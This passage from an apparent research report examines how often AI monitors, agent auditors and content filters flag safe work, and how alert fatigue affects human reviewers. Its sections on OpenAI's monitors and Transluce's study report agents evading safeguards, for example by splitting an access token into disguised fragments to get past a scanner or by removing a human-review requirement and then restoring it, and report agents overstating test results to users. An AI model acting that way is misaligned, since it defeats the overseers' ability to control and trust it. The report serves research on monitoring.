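Few of these reports seem to work as alarms. Of the investigations that the tax authority's criminal division opened that year, 11.7% began with a filing from a bank or other business, while 88.6% involved a main subject who already appeared in at least one filing. Both figures include routine reports of large cash transactions. Investigators mostly start with a suspect and then search the archive, and government users ran more than 63.9 million searches that year. A weak report can still be useful in an archive, because nobody has to read it until a search turns it up. Takáts's model covers only reports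 that investigators use to decide where to look, so it probably overstates the damage from excessive filing when people mainly search the reports. Reviewers who work through a queue of AI flags, by contrast, have to read the weak ones too.

Regulators have begun to reduce the pressure on banks to file suspicious activity reports. Guidance from October 2025 clarifies that a bank need not report a customer merely because a transaction is close to $10,000, according to Orrick's *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025). The credit-union regulator NCUA (2025), which joined in the guidance, adds that banks don't have to document a decision not to file. If staff have to justify only their decisions not to file, filing becomes the easy choice in every doubtful case.

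In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a broader reform. According to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026), Treasury officials had complained that the system too often measured success by the volume of paperwork. The law firm Paul, Weiss explains that regulators would concentrate on banks that fail to set up an effective programme, and would generally punish lapses in running one only if they were "significant or systemic". Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July. Large fines for wilful violations continue, including a record $125 million for the brokerage arm of UBS in August. If regulators adopt the proposals, a bank will have less to fear from an isolated miss, which is close to Takáts's idea of a safe harbour.

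### Instructions, policies and test sets

AI monitors have the same incentive problem, and operators can also set a threshold too low without noticing, for technical reasons. A language-model monitor may have no numerical threshold. If it is told to flag a case "when in doubt", the threshold depends on how the model interprets doubt, and it can shift when the operator switches models. Such an instruction suits the first stage of a cascade but is much less suitable when the flags go straight to people.

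An instruction can also cause too many flags by requiring proof that a run was safe rather than evidence that it was harmful. A monitor instructed to approve an agent's run only if it can confirm that every step was safe will flag any run with an incomplete record. Most harmless runs contain no proof that they are harmless, so the monitor will flag most of them.

Vague policies add to the problem. If a policy tells a monitor to flag "concerning behaviour", the monitor's owner has to guess how someone will judge a case after something has gone wrong, and few cases are certain to look innocent in hindsight. But vagueness doesn't seem to be enough on its own. The Dutch banks reported less after they received a more subjective reporting criterion in 2005, even though that criterion soon accounted for 94% of their reports. A vague rule seems to lead to too many flags mainly when the penalties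 for misses are heavy.

Test sets can mislead even an operator who has carefully weighed false alarms against missed violations. Many contain equal numbers of violations and harmless cases, like *PreAct-Bench*, the test of unethical agent plans described above. Suppose an operator tunes a monitor on such a set until its scores are accurate, so that half of the cases with a score of 0.5 are violations, and then deploys it where only 1% of cases are violations. Before the monitor reads a case, the odds that it is a violation are now 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1. If the cases otherwise resemble those in the test, a score of 0.5 now means a 1% probability of a violation, and a case needs a score of 0.99 to have an even chance of being one.

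An operator who keeps the threshold at 0.5 is therefore treating a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, perhaps without having considered the question. The threshold, which was right for the test, is wrong for the traffic, even though the monitor hasn't got any worse.

### What the monitor gets to read

The material a monitor reads can also shift its threshold for flagging. Chen, Zheng and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), using five language models as monitors of another AI's recommendations. They built 19 tasks from real restaurant reviews. In one, a user wants a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. The AI recommends either a place that meets all three criteria or one that is too expensive. The monitor must then accept the recommendation or reject it, which this report treats as a flag.

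The researchers kept the recommendation and the evidence the same and varied the procedural trace, a written account of the steps the assistant supposedly took. Versions had either no trace, a short summary, a detailed walk through each criterion, or a detailed trace with an explicit claim that the assistant had double-checked the criterion that the wrong answer violates. They also varied whether each review was labelled with the restaurant's name. In total they analysed 4,551 judgments.

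A confident account of careful checking led the monitors to flag more work, rather than accept more bad work. When the reviews had no labels, adding a detailed trace raised false alarms from 39% to 60% of correct recommendations, averaged over the five models. Misses fell from 1.4% to 0%.

Chen and colleagues analysed this with signal detection theory, which separates how well a judge can tell two kinds of cases apart from how readily it raises an alarm. The usual measures are

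d′ = z(recall) − z(false positive rate)

c = −½ × [z(recall) + z(false positive rate)]

where z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means a greater readiness to flag. With a detailed trace, d′ hardly changed, going from 2.42 to 2.66, but c fell from −0.94 to −1.59. The models had become more suspicious without becoming much better at spotting errors. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, which on its own would have looked like a loss of ability.

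The averages hide large differences between models. With the most elaborate trace, the open model Qwen3-Next-80B rejected 96% of correct recommendations, up from 58% without a trace. If errors were rare, its flags would have a lift of at most 1.04. Gemma 3 27B's rejection rate rose from 37% to 58%, and MiniMax M2.5's from 53% to 75%. The rates for two Claude Opus models rose much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. The two share a developer, so the experiment can't show what made them more robust.

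In about 60% of the false alarms without labels, the model explained that it couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. With labels, no model gave this reason, and the three open models' false alarm rates with the most elaborate trace fell by 21 to 32 percentage points. Longer traces still raised these models' false alarm rates even with labels, in Qwen's case from 25% to 65%. In about half of the remaining false alarms across all five models, the model rejected a recommendation because no review confirmed that it met one of the criteria. It treated an unconfirmed recommendation as a wrong one, which a badly written instruction can also cause a monitor to do.

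Qwen's stated confidence did not help identify its false alarms. It averaged 94.4 out of 100 when the model wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. Gemma's stated confidence was noticeably lower for false alarms, averaging 75.6 compared with 91.3 for correct acceptances.

The tasks were easy in one respect, because the review that exposed the error was always on the screen. The models caught nearly every error even without a trace, so extra suspicion could catch few more. Misses fell from 1.4% to 0%, a difference of only about four judgments out of 285, while false alarms rose by about 60. A detailed trace might help more, or mislead more, where errors are hard to find.

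Chen and colleagues also calculated that the detailed trace is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm. In 1,000 recommendations, half of them wrong, the trace prevents seven misses and adds 105 false alarms. This calculation again assumes that half of all cases are violations. If 1% of the recommendations were wrong and the error rates stayed the same, a miss would have to be about 1,500 times as bad as a false alarm.

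## How often agent monitors and content filters flag safe work

When researchers ask general-purpose language models to check an AI agent's work step by step, most of the models interrupt more than half of the runs that were going well. Content filters for chatbots usually have lower false alarm rates, though these vary widely. The studies are hard to compare because each defines a violation differently and most researchers construct their test cases.

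### Auditors that judge a run as it unfolds

In *AgentForesight* (2026), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested language models as online auditors, which read a run while it is in progress. After each step, the auditor sees everything up to that point and must either let the run continue or raise an alarm, naming the faulty step and the agent responsible. An early alarm lets someone step in before a mistake spreads, but the auditor has to decide without knowing what the agents will do next or whether they will succeed.

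A violation here is a "decisive error", the earliest step whose correction would have turned a failed run into a successful one. In one run, a search agent returned the town of Horwich when the right answer was Bolton, and the managing agent passed the mistake on. A "safe" run is a successful run without such an error. The study therefore measures false alarms about mistakes rather than misconduct.

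The researchers collected 2,272 runs in which teams of agents, all using GPT-5.4-mini, worked on mathematics, coding and research questions. Of these, 1,158 were safe and 1,114 failed. More than half of the failures started as successful runs in which the researchers planted an error. When agents failed on their own, GPT-5.4 proposed a decisive step, and at least two of three further checks by the same model had to confirm it.

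The test used 332 runs the researchers had held back from training, 169 of them safe. The table shows how many safe runs each auditor interrupted at least once, and how often it named exactly the right step in a failed run. The last column gives the highest lift an alarm could have if failures were rare, assuming the auditor caught every failure.

| Auditor | Safe runs with an alarm | Exact step found in failed runs | Highest possible lift |
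|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 10.4% | 1.02 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 90.5% | 20.9% | 1.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.8% | 38.0% | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.6% | 33.1% | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.9% | 38.0% | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.8% | 47.2% | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.8% | 38.0% | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.2% | 36.2% | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.2% | 54.0% | 2.3 |
| AgentForesight-7B (trained for the task) | 2.4% | 59.5% | 42 |

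A run that GPT-4.1 flags would be at most 1.2 times as likely to fail as the average run, so GPT-4.1's alarms would barely help anyone decide which runs to stop. Part of the problem is that false alarms add up over a run. The runs averaged 11.5 steps, and if steps were independent, a false alarm rate of about 5% per step would produce DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 43% rate per run. GPT-4.1's rate would have to be about 16% per step, which is poor even for a single judgment.

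Training Qwen2.5-7B to produce AgentForesight-7B cut its false alarms from 46% to 2.4%. In the first stage, the researchers showed the model pairs of partial runs that differed only in whether they included the decisive error. The correct verdict was "alarm" for the run with the error and "continue" for the other. In the second stage, they rewarded the model for letting safe runs continue and for identifying the right step and agent, and penalised false alarms and misses equally. The best result required both stages. When the researchers trained the model in a single stage, it learned to call everything safe.

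The trained auditor had a low false alarm rate and still caught most failures, raising an alarm in 125 of the 163 failed runs (77%). If failures are rare, a run it flags is about 32 times as likely to have failed as a run picked at random. If one run in ten failed, 78% of its alarms would be correct. At the same failure rate, at most 20% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's alarms would be correct, even if it caught every failure.

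However, the 2.4% is based on only four false alarms, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 6%. The test runs also came from the same collection as the training runs. Zhang and colleagues tested the auditor on an outside benchmark, where it again located errors better than the other models, but that benchmark contains only failed runs, so it can't measure false alarms.

The safe runs were also unusually clean. The researchers discarded successful runs that contained tool errors or steps that strayed from the agents' stated goal. Real agents often hit an error and recover, and an auditor may mistake such a recovery for a failure. Three of the trained auditor's four false alarms were of this kind. In one, a checking agent marked a correct answer as wrong and corrected itself on the next step, but the auditor had already raised the alarm.

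### Misses against false alarms

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, tested 22 models on finished work, which is an easier setting because the monitor can read everything before it decides. The benchmark pairs 1,505 examples of misbehaviour with 1,505 harmless responses to the same requests, so half of all cases are violations. It covers three types:

- **Safety and permission violations** include insecure code and help with harmful requests.
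- **Sycophancy and bias** cases contain a hint that leads a model to a wrong answer. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly without the hint.
- **Specification gaming** means exploiting a loophole in the task, such as inventing academic references after learning that nobody will check them. Two experts had to agree on each case.

The monitors' miss rates ranged from under 10% of violations to about 70%. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed the least but had somewhat elevated false alarm rates, while two Llama 3.1 models flagged harmless work most often. The correlation accounts for only about 29% of the variation between models, so a lower miss rate does not always come with more false alarms. Grok 4 Fast and GLM-4.7 did comparatively well on both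 measures, and many models did worse than others on both.

When Yang and colleagues asked monitors to quote evidence for any misbehaviour they found, the monitors missed fewer safety violations but raised many more false alarms. The researchers suggest that the request encourages a monitor to read too much into text that looks alarming and is easy to quote. Asking for evidence helped little with sycophancy and bias, where the fault is often spread over a long line of reasoning.

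Some of the apparent false alarms may be correct. For harmful requests, the researchers labeled replies as harmless or harmful using an older data set in which people had chosen the better of two chatbot replies. But a person may have chosen a reply only because the other was worse. The small model Qwen3-4B flagged 51% of the supposedly harmless replies in this group, compared with 5% or 6% in the sycophancy groups. Wrong labels could explain part of that difference.

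Yang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on different kinds of misbehaviour. After training on insecure code, the share of insecure code it missed in the test fell from 59% to zero, and its false alarm rate there fell from 29% to 3%. But the share of specification gaming in code that it missed rose from 49% to 86%. After training on biased answers to questions, the model missed little misbehaviour of any kind but flagged between 64% and 93% of harmless work. These results are a reason for caution about AgentForesight-7B too, because a monitor trained on one kind of fault can be selective on that kind and much worse on others.

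### Violations that build up over several steps

An agent can read a confidential file, summarise it and email the summary to an outsider, and each step may look harmless by itself. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) studied such sequences in 357 runs of Claude Sonnet on 40 invented office and technical tasks in a simulated environment. A run counted as a violation if the agent gained access to sensitive data and then took an irreversible action over the network. Fixed rules labelled most steps according to the tool and the sensitivity of the files, and a language model labelled the rest. Of the 72 test runs, 38 (53%) were violations.

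| Monitor | Violations flagged (of 38) | Safe runs flagged (of 34) |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 17 (44.7%) | 19 (55.9%) |
| Claude Haiku, one action at a time | 20 (52.6%) | 13 (38.2%) |
| Claude Haiku, with the three latest actions | 22 (57.9%) | 16 (47.1%) |
| The researchers' own monitor | 36 (94.7%) | 4 (11.8%) |

The keyword rules did worse than chance, flagging safe runs more often than violations. Without context, 61% of the runs Claude Haiku flagged were violations, compared with 53% of all runs, a lift of only 1.15. Dhodapkar and Pishori conclude that more context made the judge flag more runs without helping it distinguish violations from safe runs. That may be right, but the judge made only two more detections and three more false alarms with context, a difference that could easily be chance.

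Their own monitor tracks which data and tools an agent has used, and looks up how often similar runs of the same task type ended in a violation. In this data, task type alone predicts violations very well. All 100 communication runs and 80 of 100 data-handling runs were violations, but only six of 157 runs on system administration and debugging were. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run, without reading any of them, would have caught 97% of violations and flagged 12% of safe runs. The monitor's impressive results therefore can't show that it distinguishes a careless email from a careful one.

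The labels come from rules that check whether an agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not whether it removed the sensitive parts first. Some of Claude Haiku's apparent misses may therefore have been safe emails.

### Content filters on harmless messages

Guardrails are models that read the messages going into or out of a chatbot and block harmful ones. Researchers often measure their false alarms with XSTest and OR-Bench, two test sets designed to reveal excessive refusals. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives the example of a harmless question about how to "kill" a computer process. The paper's guardrail flagged 4.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest.

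Results on OR-Bench range widely. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) found that Llama Guard, a guardrail from Meta, rejected 2.2% of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts and 1.4% of 805 other harmless prompts. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found that a chatbot with a different guard model failed to answer 35% of 400 OR-Bench prompts, but that 35% includes prompts the chatbot itself refused. On a separate set of 100 harmless prompts, the chatbot refused 8% without the guard model and left 26% unanswered with it, so the guard added about 18 percentage points.

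Operators who use several filters get false alarms from all of them. When the same researchers combined the refusals from six other safeguards, they found that 56 of the 100 harmless prompts were refused by at least one, compared with 39 for the worst single safeguard.

Some guardrails set their threshold for flagging content too low for most uses. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guardrails on prompts, models' reasoning and final answers. LlamaGuard-2 and the ShieldGemma models had much higher false positive rates than miss rates on all three, while other guardrails let through much of the unsafe content. A single typical false alarm rate would hide these differences.

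*PGuard* (2026) tests versions of one guardrail on real harmless traffic and on XSTest and OR-Bench, two benchmarks with prompts chosen to look dangerous. The versions wrongly blocked between 6% and 15% of benchmark prompts on average, compared with 3.7% to 5.1% of real text messages and less than 1% of real messages that combined text with other media, such as images. As expected, this guardrail's false alarm rates were therefore higher on the benchmarks than on real traffic.

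Even a 4% false positive rate produces a long queue on a large service. If people send a million messages a day and 1,000 of them are harmful, a guardrail that catches every harmful message but also flags 4% of the safe ones flags about 41,000 messages, and only 2.4% of those flags are correct. Automatic sanctions based on these flags would mostly penalize innocent users.

### OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents

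OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents raises alerts much more rarely. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes the monitor's first five months, when it checked tens of millions of runs. The monitor uses GPT-5.4 Thinking to review the entire conversation, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls. It assigns a category and a severity level within 30 minutes of the end of a session, and staff review the cases that look suspicious. It covers more than 99.9% of the agents' traffic.

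The monitor raised only about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, at most one per 10,000 runs, and many came from deliberate tests. It is therefore selective at that level, though the figure doesn't include milder flags. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for conduct such as coherent scheming.

The number of alerts doesn't show how many violations the monitor missed. Suppose it read ten million runs and 500 of its 1,000 alerts were correct. Its recall would be 50% if there were 1,000 real violations and 0.5% if there were 100,000, but staff would see the same 1,000 alerts with the same precision in both cases. Similarly, if there were no alerts at the highest level, that could mean that no agent schemed or that the monitor failed to recognise scheming.

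OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure misses on real traffic. It cites the match with employees' own reports, which GovAI observed may prove little, and a perfect score in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code. OpenAI says this test is easier than real monitoring in several respects.

The evidence that the alerts were useful is better. In one case, an agent received an "Access is denied" error and tried to get around it by disguising suspicious content and splitting it into small steps, then switched to a permitted approach. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this behaviour. Changing them made similar incidents less frequent but did not eliminate them.

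OpenAI later added a monitor that works during a run, much like the online auditors in AgentForesight. The company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that a model designed to work for long periods had repeatedly evaded restrictions. When a scanner blocked its attempt to use an access token, for instance, the model split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them while the program was running. OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built the monitor, which follows the whole run and can pause it. The user can then resume the work if the alarm was false.

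OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct and missed only low-severity cases. It calls the first version "deliberately conservative" and has since tuned it to interrupt less often. Starting strict and loosening later is sensible for a model that has already broken out of its restrictions, but OpenAI gives no false alarm rate from before or after the tuning.

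### Misbehaviour in real coding sessions

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the AI research lab Transluce searched about 8,600 real coding sessions for two kinds of misbehaviour. The sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and from the lab's own work. "Overselling" means presenting the work to the user more favourably than the evidence supports, such as reporting that tests passed when the agent never ran them. "Monitor evasion" means weakening a check on the agent's work without the user's permission.

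| | Sessions | Flagged | Flagged as severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overselling, SWE-chat | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Monitor evasion, SWE-chat | 4,990 | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Overselling, Transluce's own sessions | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion, Transluce's own sessions | 3,671 | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The judge was Claude Opus 5, which followed a detailed written procedure. To judge overselling, it had to list the agent's claims, look for evidence of each in the record, and decide whether a reasonable user would be misled. Claude Fable drafted the instructions from descriptions and examples, and the researchers revised them by hand. They tried the judge on 100 random sessions, checked its severe verdicts, and compared its results with a small set they labelled themselves. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then made the best case against each severe verdict and decided whether to overturn it. The researchers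 reviewed the disagreements and revised the instructions again.

This validation mostly checked severe cases for false alarms, so the severe rates are more trustworthy than the overall ones. Transluce doesn't publish a false positive rate or a miss rate for either. The severe rates could be too low, because Transluce counted a case as severe only when the transcript contained strong evidence, and it reports that dishonesty by omission was hard to detect.

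The judge must also mark a verdict as a "tough call" when the arguments for and against misbehaviour are about equally strong, so that repeated judgments would split roughly evenly, or when it has reversed its initial verdict while working through the case. Possible disagreement from a stricter or more lenient reader is not enough. In one example, an agent listed a new menu link as "verified working" although it couldn't see the page, which was behind a login. The claim was plausible because the agent had written the link and deployed the code successfully. A yes-or-no flag would make this case look as certain as an invented test result. Transluce's published charts separate severe cases from milder ones, but not tough calls from clear ones.

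Many of the milder flags are probably correct if evading a monitor is defined broadly. That definition would include an agent that habitually adds an option to skip automatic checks, even when a person will still review the code before anyone uses it. In a severe case, an agent would remove the requirement for human review, merge its code into the main version and then restore the requirement.

In SWE-chat, 1.8% of sessions are severe and 34.7% are flagged for overselling. For an operator who only wants to find severe cases, the general overselling flag therefore has a precision of about 5% and a lift of about 3. The flag for monitor evasion has a precision of 13% and a lift of nearly 7. Operators would find the cases that need urgent attention mainly through the separate severity label.

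### Whether test results carry over to real traffic

Base rates can differ widely between two collections of real work. In the Transluce figures, the same judge flagged monitor evasion about 20 times as often in SWE-chat as in the lab's own sessions. One reason is that many sessions had no review rules for an agent to evade. A single SWE-chat user, whose projects had explicit rules for code review, accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases. An operator with strict rules could therefore see many more violations than one with none, even if both used the same agent.

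Precision depends on the base rate, so precision measured on a balanced benchmark will not carry over to real use. A false positive rate doesn't depend on the base rate and might carry over, but only if the harmless cases in the test resemble those in real use. The test cases could be harder, as in PGuard's stress tests, or easier, as in AgentForesight's cleaned-up runs. The choice of harmless cases can greatly change the measured rate, as the two sets of clean runs in StepShield showed.

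Constructed runs can also look artificial. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs of transcripts, one from a simulated test of a coding agent and one from real use of Claude Code, and asked which was more realistic. It chose the simulated one only 4.6% of the time. That rose to 32.8% when the simulation had access to real system prompts, tools and code, but a model that couldn't tell them apart would be expected to choose it 50% of the time. A monitor could rely on the same artificial features to recognise planted violations, and would then do worse on real ones.

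One compromise is to insert known failures into real sessions. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, did this with failures such as exposed passwords and unwanted deletions. It then had 16 models score 2,904 coding runs for severity from 1 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to give harsher scores, and Claude Sonnet and Opus milder ones. If an operator sends every run above a fixed score to a reviewer, switching the scoring model could therefore be enough to make the flag rate jump.

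Better public data would help. *MALT* (2025) provides 10,919 labelled transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks, to address the lack of realistic cases with known answers.

Many of the models in these tests are also old. AutoMonitor-Bench includes Mixtral 8x7B from 2023 and GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 from 2024, partly because the researchers chose mostly cheap models. AgentForesight includes Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 from 2024 and GPT-4.1 from early 2025. The 43% to 98% range is therefore a poor estimate of what the best current models would do. But newer or larger models aren't always more selective. For example, GPT-4.1 interrupted nearly twice as many safe runs as the older and much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

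## How a flood of alerts changes the people who review it

A flag has no effect until someone acts on it, so the ability of a pipeline to catch violations depends on its reviewers as well as its monitor. If a monitor flags 80% of violations and reviewers recognise half of those, the pipeline catches 40%:

pipeline recall = monitor recall × reviewer recall

Reviewers tend to catch a smaller share of real problems when flags multiply and most of them are false. Hospitals, where flags are called alerts or alarms, have studied this the longest. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a review of prescribing software, describes alert fatigue as a doctor's declining response to a type of alert after repeated exposure. The decline can also spread to other types of alert.

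Flagging more cases can therefore lead reviewers to find fewer violations. Of the two invented monitors in the first table above, the selective one raises 80 flags, 16 of them correct, and the weak one raises 950, 19 of them correct. If reviewers recognise 60% of the flagged violations in the short queue but only 20% in the long one, they find nine or ten violations with the selective monitor and about four with the weak one.

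Reviewers may miss more because they run out of time, because they have learned to distrust the monitor, or because people are bad at spotting things that rarely appear. Hiring more reviewers only helps with the lack of time.

### Too little time

In an eight-hour day, a reviewer can spend six minutes on each of 80 flags but only 30 seconds on each of 950. Thirty seconds is not enough to read an agent's trajectory, let alone judge it. Review can also take expertise, as Srikumar and Nguyen point out in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (2026). If a monitor flags a bank's agent while it is signing up a client, the reviewer needs knowledge of banking as well as time to decide whether the agent made a defensible judgment or a discriminatory one.

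Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate the effects of overload from those of growing numbness to alerts. They studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Over three and a half years, the clinicians' software showed them about 1.3 million reminders (for example, that a patient was due for a vaccine) and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

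Clinicians who received one more reminder per visit were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. But the number of visits a clinician handled in a year made no difference. The problem seems to be how many alerts a clinician gets at once, rather than how busy they are in general.

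Fatigue may not explain all of this result. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. A doctor who reads every reminder carefully but only has time to act on one will accept a third of them when there are three and a quarter when there are four. That is a drop of 25%, close to the 30% in the study.

Ancker and colleagues found little evidence that people become numb to an alert over time. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one of six new reminders. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. But six reminders is a small sample, and an earlier randomised study that they cite found that responses to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

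### Learned distrust

The second cause is the "cry wolf" effect. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019), operators who get frequent false alarms can lose trust in the system and respond more slowly or not at all.

Some of this distrust is sensible, because nobody should treat every flag as an emergency when only 2% are correct. The damage comes from how people cut back their responses. Ancker and colleagues mention "probability matching", in which people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are right. If a monitor's precision is 20% and a reviewer investigates a random 20% of its flags, the reviewer finds only a fifth of the flagged violations. Investigating the most suspicious 20% would find more, but the reviewer needs information besides the flag to identify them.

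The evidence for the cry-wolf effect is mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026) cites simulator studies in which frequent false alarms made drivers less likely to heed collision warnings, and others in which the false alarm rate made little difference to how often drivers complied. In the paper's second experiment, participants ignored both reliable and unreliable warning sounds.

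### Rare targets

People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, even if they have time and no reason for distrust. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this in a breast cancer screening service. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the radiologists' normal work, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 images in one session, where half showed cancer. The radiologists in the clinic missed a much higher share of the cancers, 30% according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

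A special reading session differs from a working day in more than the number of cancers, but laboratory results point in the same direction. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in an artificial baggage-screening task, reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. One reason is that people get used to answering "nothing there" and start to give that answer too quickly. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) lists airport security officers and drivers among the people who show the effect, and *Hacking The Human* examines it in an email task as something attackers could exploit.

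The share of real targets in a reviewer's queue of flags is the monitor's precision. The selective monitor raises that share from 2% to 20%, which makes the reviewer's task easier as well as shorter. The weak monitor leaves it at 2%, so its reviewers search under nearly the same conditions as they would with no monitor.

The effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences* describes an earlier attempt that tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. The only one that helped was bursts of trials with many targets, in which people learned whether they had been right. It also increased false alarms, which suggests that people had become more willing to report a target rather than better at recognising one.

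### Compliance and reliance

Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes between compliance, which is acting when a warning system raises an alarm, and reliance, which is trusting that all is well when it is silent. For example, a cockpit light might warn of ice in the carburettor, which can stop the engine. A pilot who responds when the light comes on is complying, and one who doesn't look for ice while the light is off is relying on it.

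A person can comply with a monitor's alerts without relying on its silence, or the reverse. False alarms mainly undermine compliance, while misses should undermine reliance, but only if people find out about them. A monitor that flags nearly everything is seldom silent, so compliance is what matters. A highly selective monitor is silent most of the time, so its users' safety depends largely on whether they are right to rely on that silence.

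### Claude Code's permission prompts

The best measurements of alert fatigue in people who supervise AI agents come from Claude Code. Each prompt in its older permission system works like a flag, which the user dismisses by clicking "approve". Over time, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue".

The 97% approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue on its own, because most commands are safe. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user who rejected only dangerous commands would approve 99.9%. Anthropic contrasts the 97% with the 39% of plans, or outlines of intended work, that users reject. Users therefore don't approve everything the agent submits. But they may also reject a plan because they disagree with how it would do the work, which is rarely a reason to reject a single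 command, so the difference doesn't measure attention alone.

Many users take steps to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules let through almost anything, for instance by allowing every command that runs Python. In all, 62% of users had either switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

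To find out how well people review the prompts they do see, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier behind auto mode.

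| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

Testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so using both checks would have caught 943 commands instead of 937. Testers might have stopped more of them if the classifier had first removed most of the prompts, but the study didn't test this.

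Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like fatigue, although testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic also doesn't report whether it placed the dangerous command at random.

The decline explains only a small part of the misses. Even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. If they had kept blocking 17% throughout, they would have stopped about 180 commands instead of 143. The other misses must have other causes, such as habits from earlier work, trouble recognising a dangerous command, or the feeling that nothing in a test environment can do much harm.

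That last possibility is the main reason not to apply the 13.6% directly to developers at work, who have their own code and passwords to lose. But the testers may also have been more careful because they were being evaluated, which would have the opposite effect. Because each tester saw just one dangerous command, the results don't show whether a few people are consistently careful or many people each notice a danger now and then.

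Anthropic also sells the product that did better. The reported results show how many dangerous commands each side blocked, but not how many of the testers' safe commands either side would have stopped. Still, a gap of 75 percentage points is too large for these weaknesses to explain. People who click through long series of prompts probably catch few dangerous commands, even if the share they catch at work is two or three times what it was in the test.

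Real sessions provide weaker support. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. A seriously harmful action, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the comparison leaves out sessions the pipeline didn't flag.

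scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (2026) analyses about 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approved or denied an agent's commands against the clock. Players missed about a third of the threats, compared with 86% in Anthropic's study. Roughly 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and players knew they were looking for them. The low-prevalence effect predicts that players would miss a smaller share, but the game and the study differ in too many other ways to say how much of the gap it explains.

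The players' vigilance also led to false alarms. They blocked a routine command for clearing old build files 45% of the time. Only about a fifth of players caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. The threat they missed most often, approving it 65% of the time, was a familiar-looking command that ran a script defined elsewhere. The script sent data to an outside server, but players could see this only by reading the history above the prompt. Even a rested and motivated reviewer can miss such a threat if the prompt doesn't show what the command will do.

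### Drug alerts and bedside alarms

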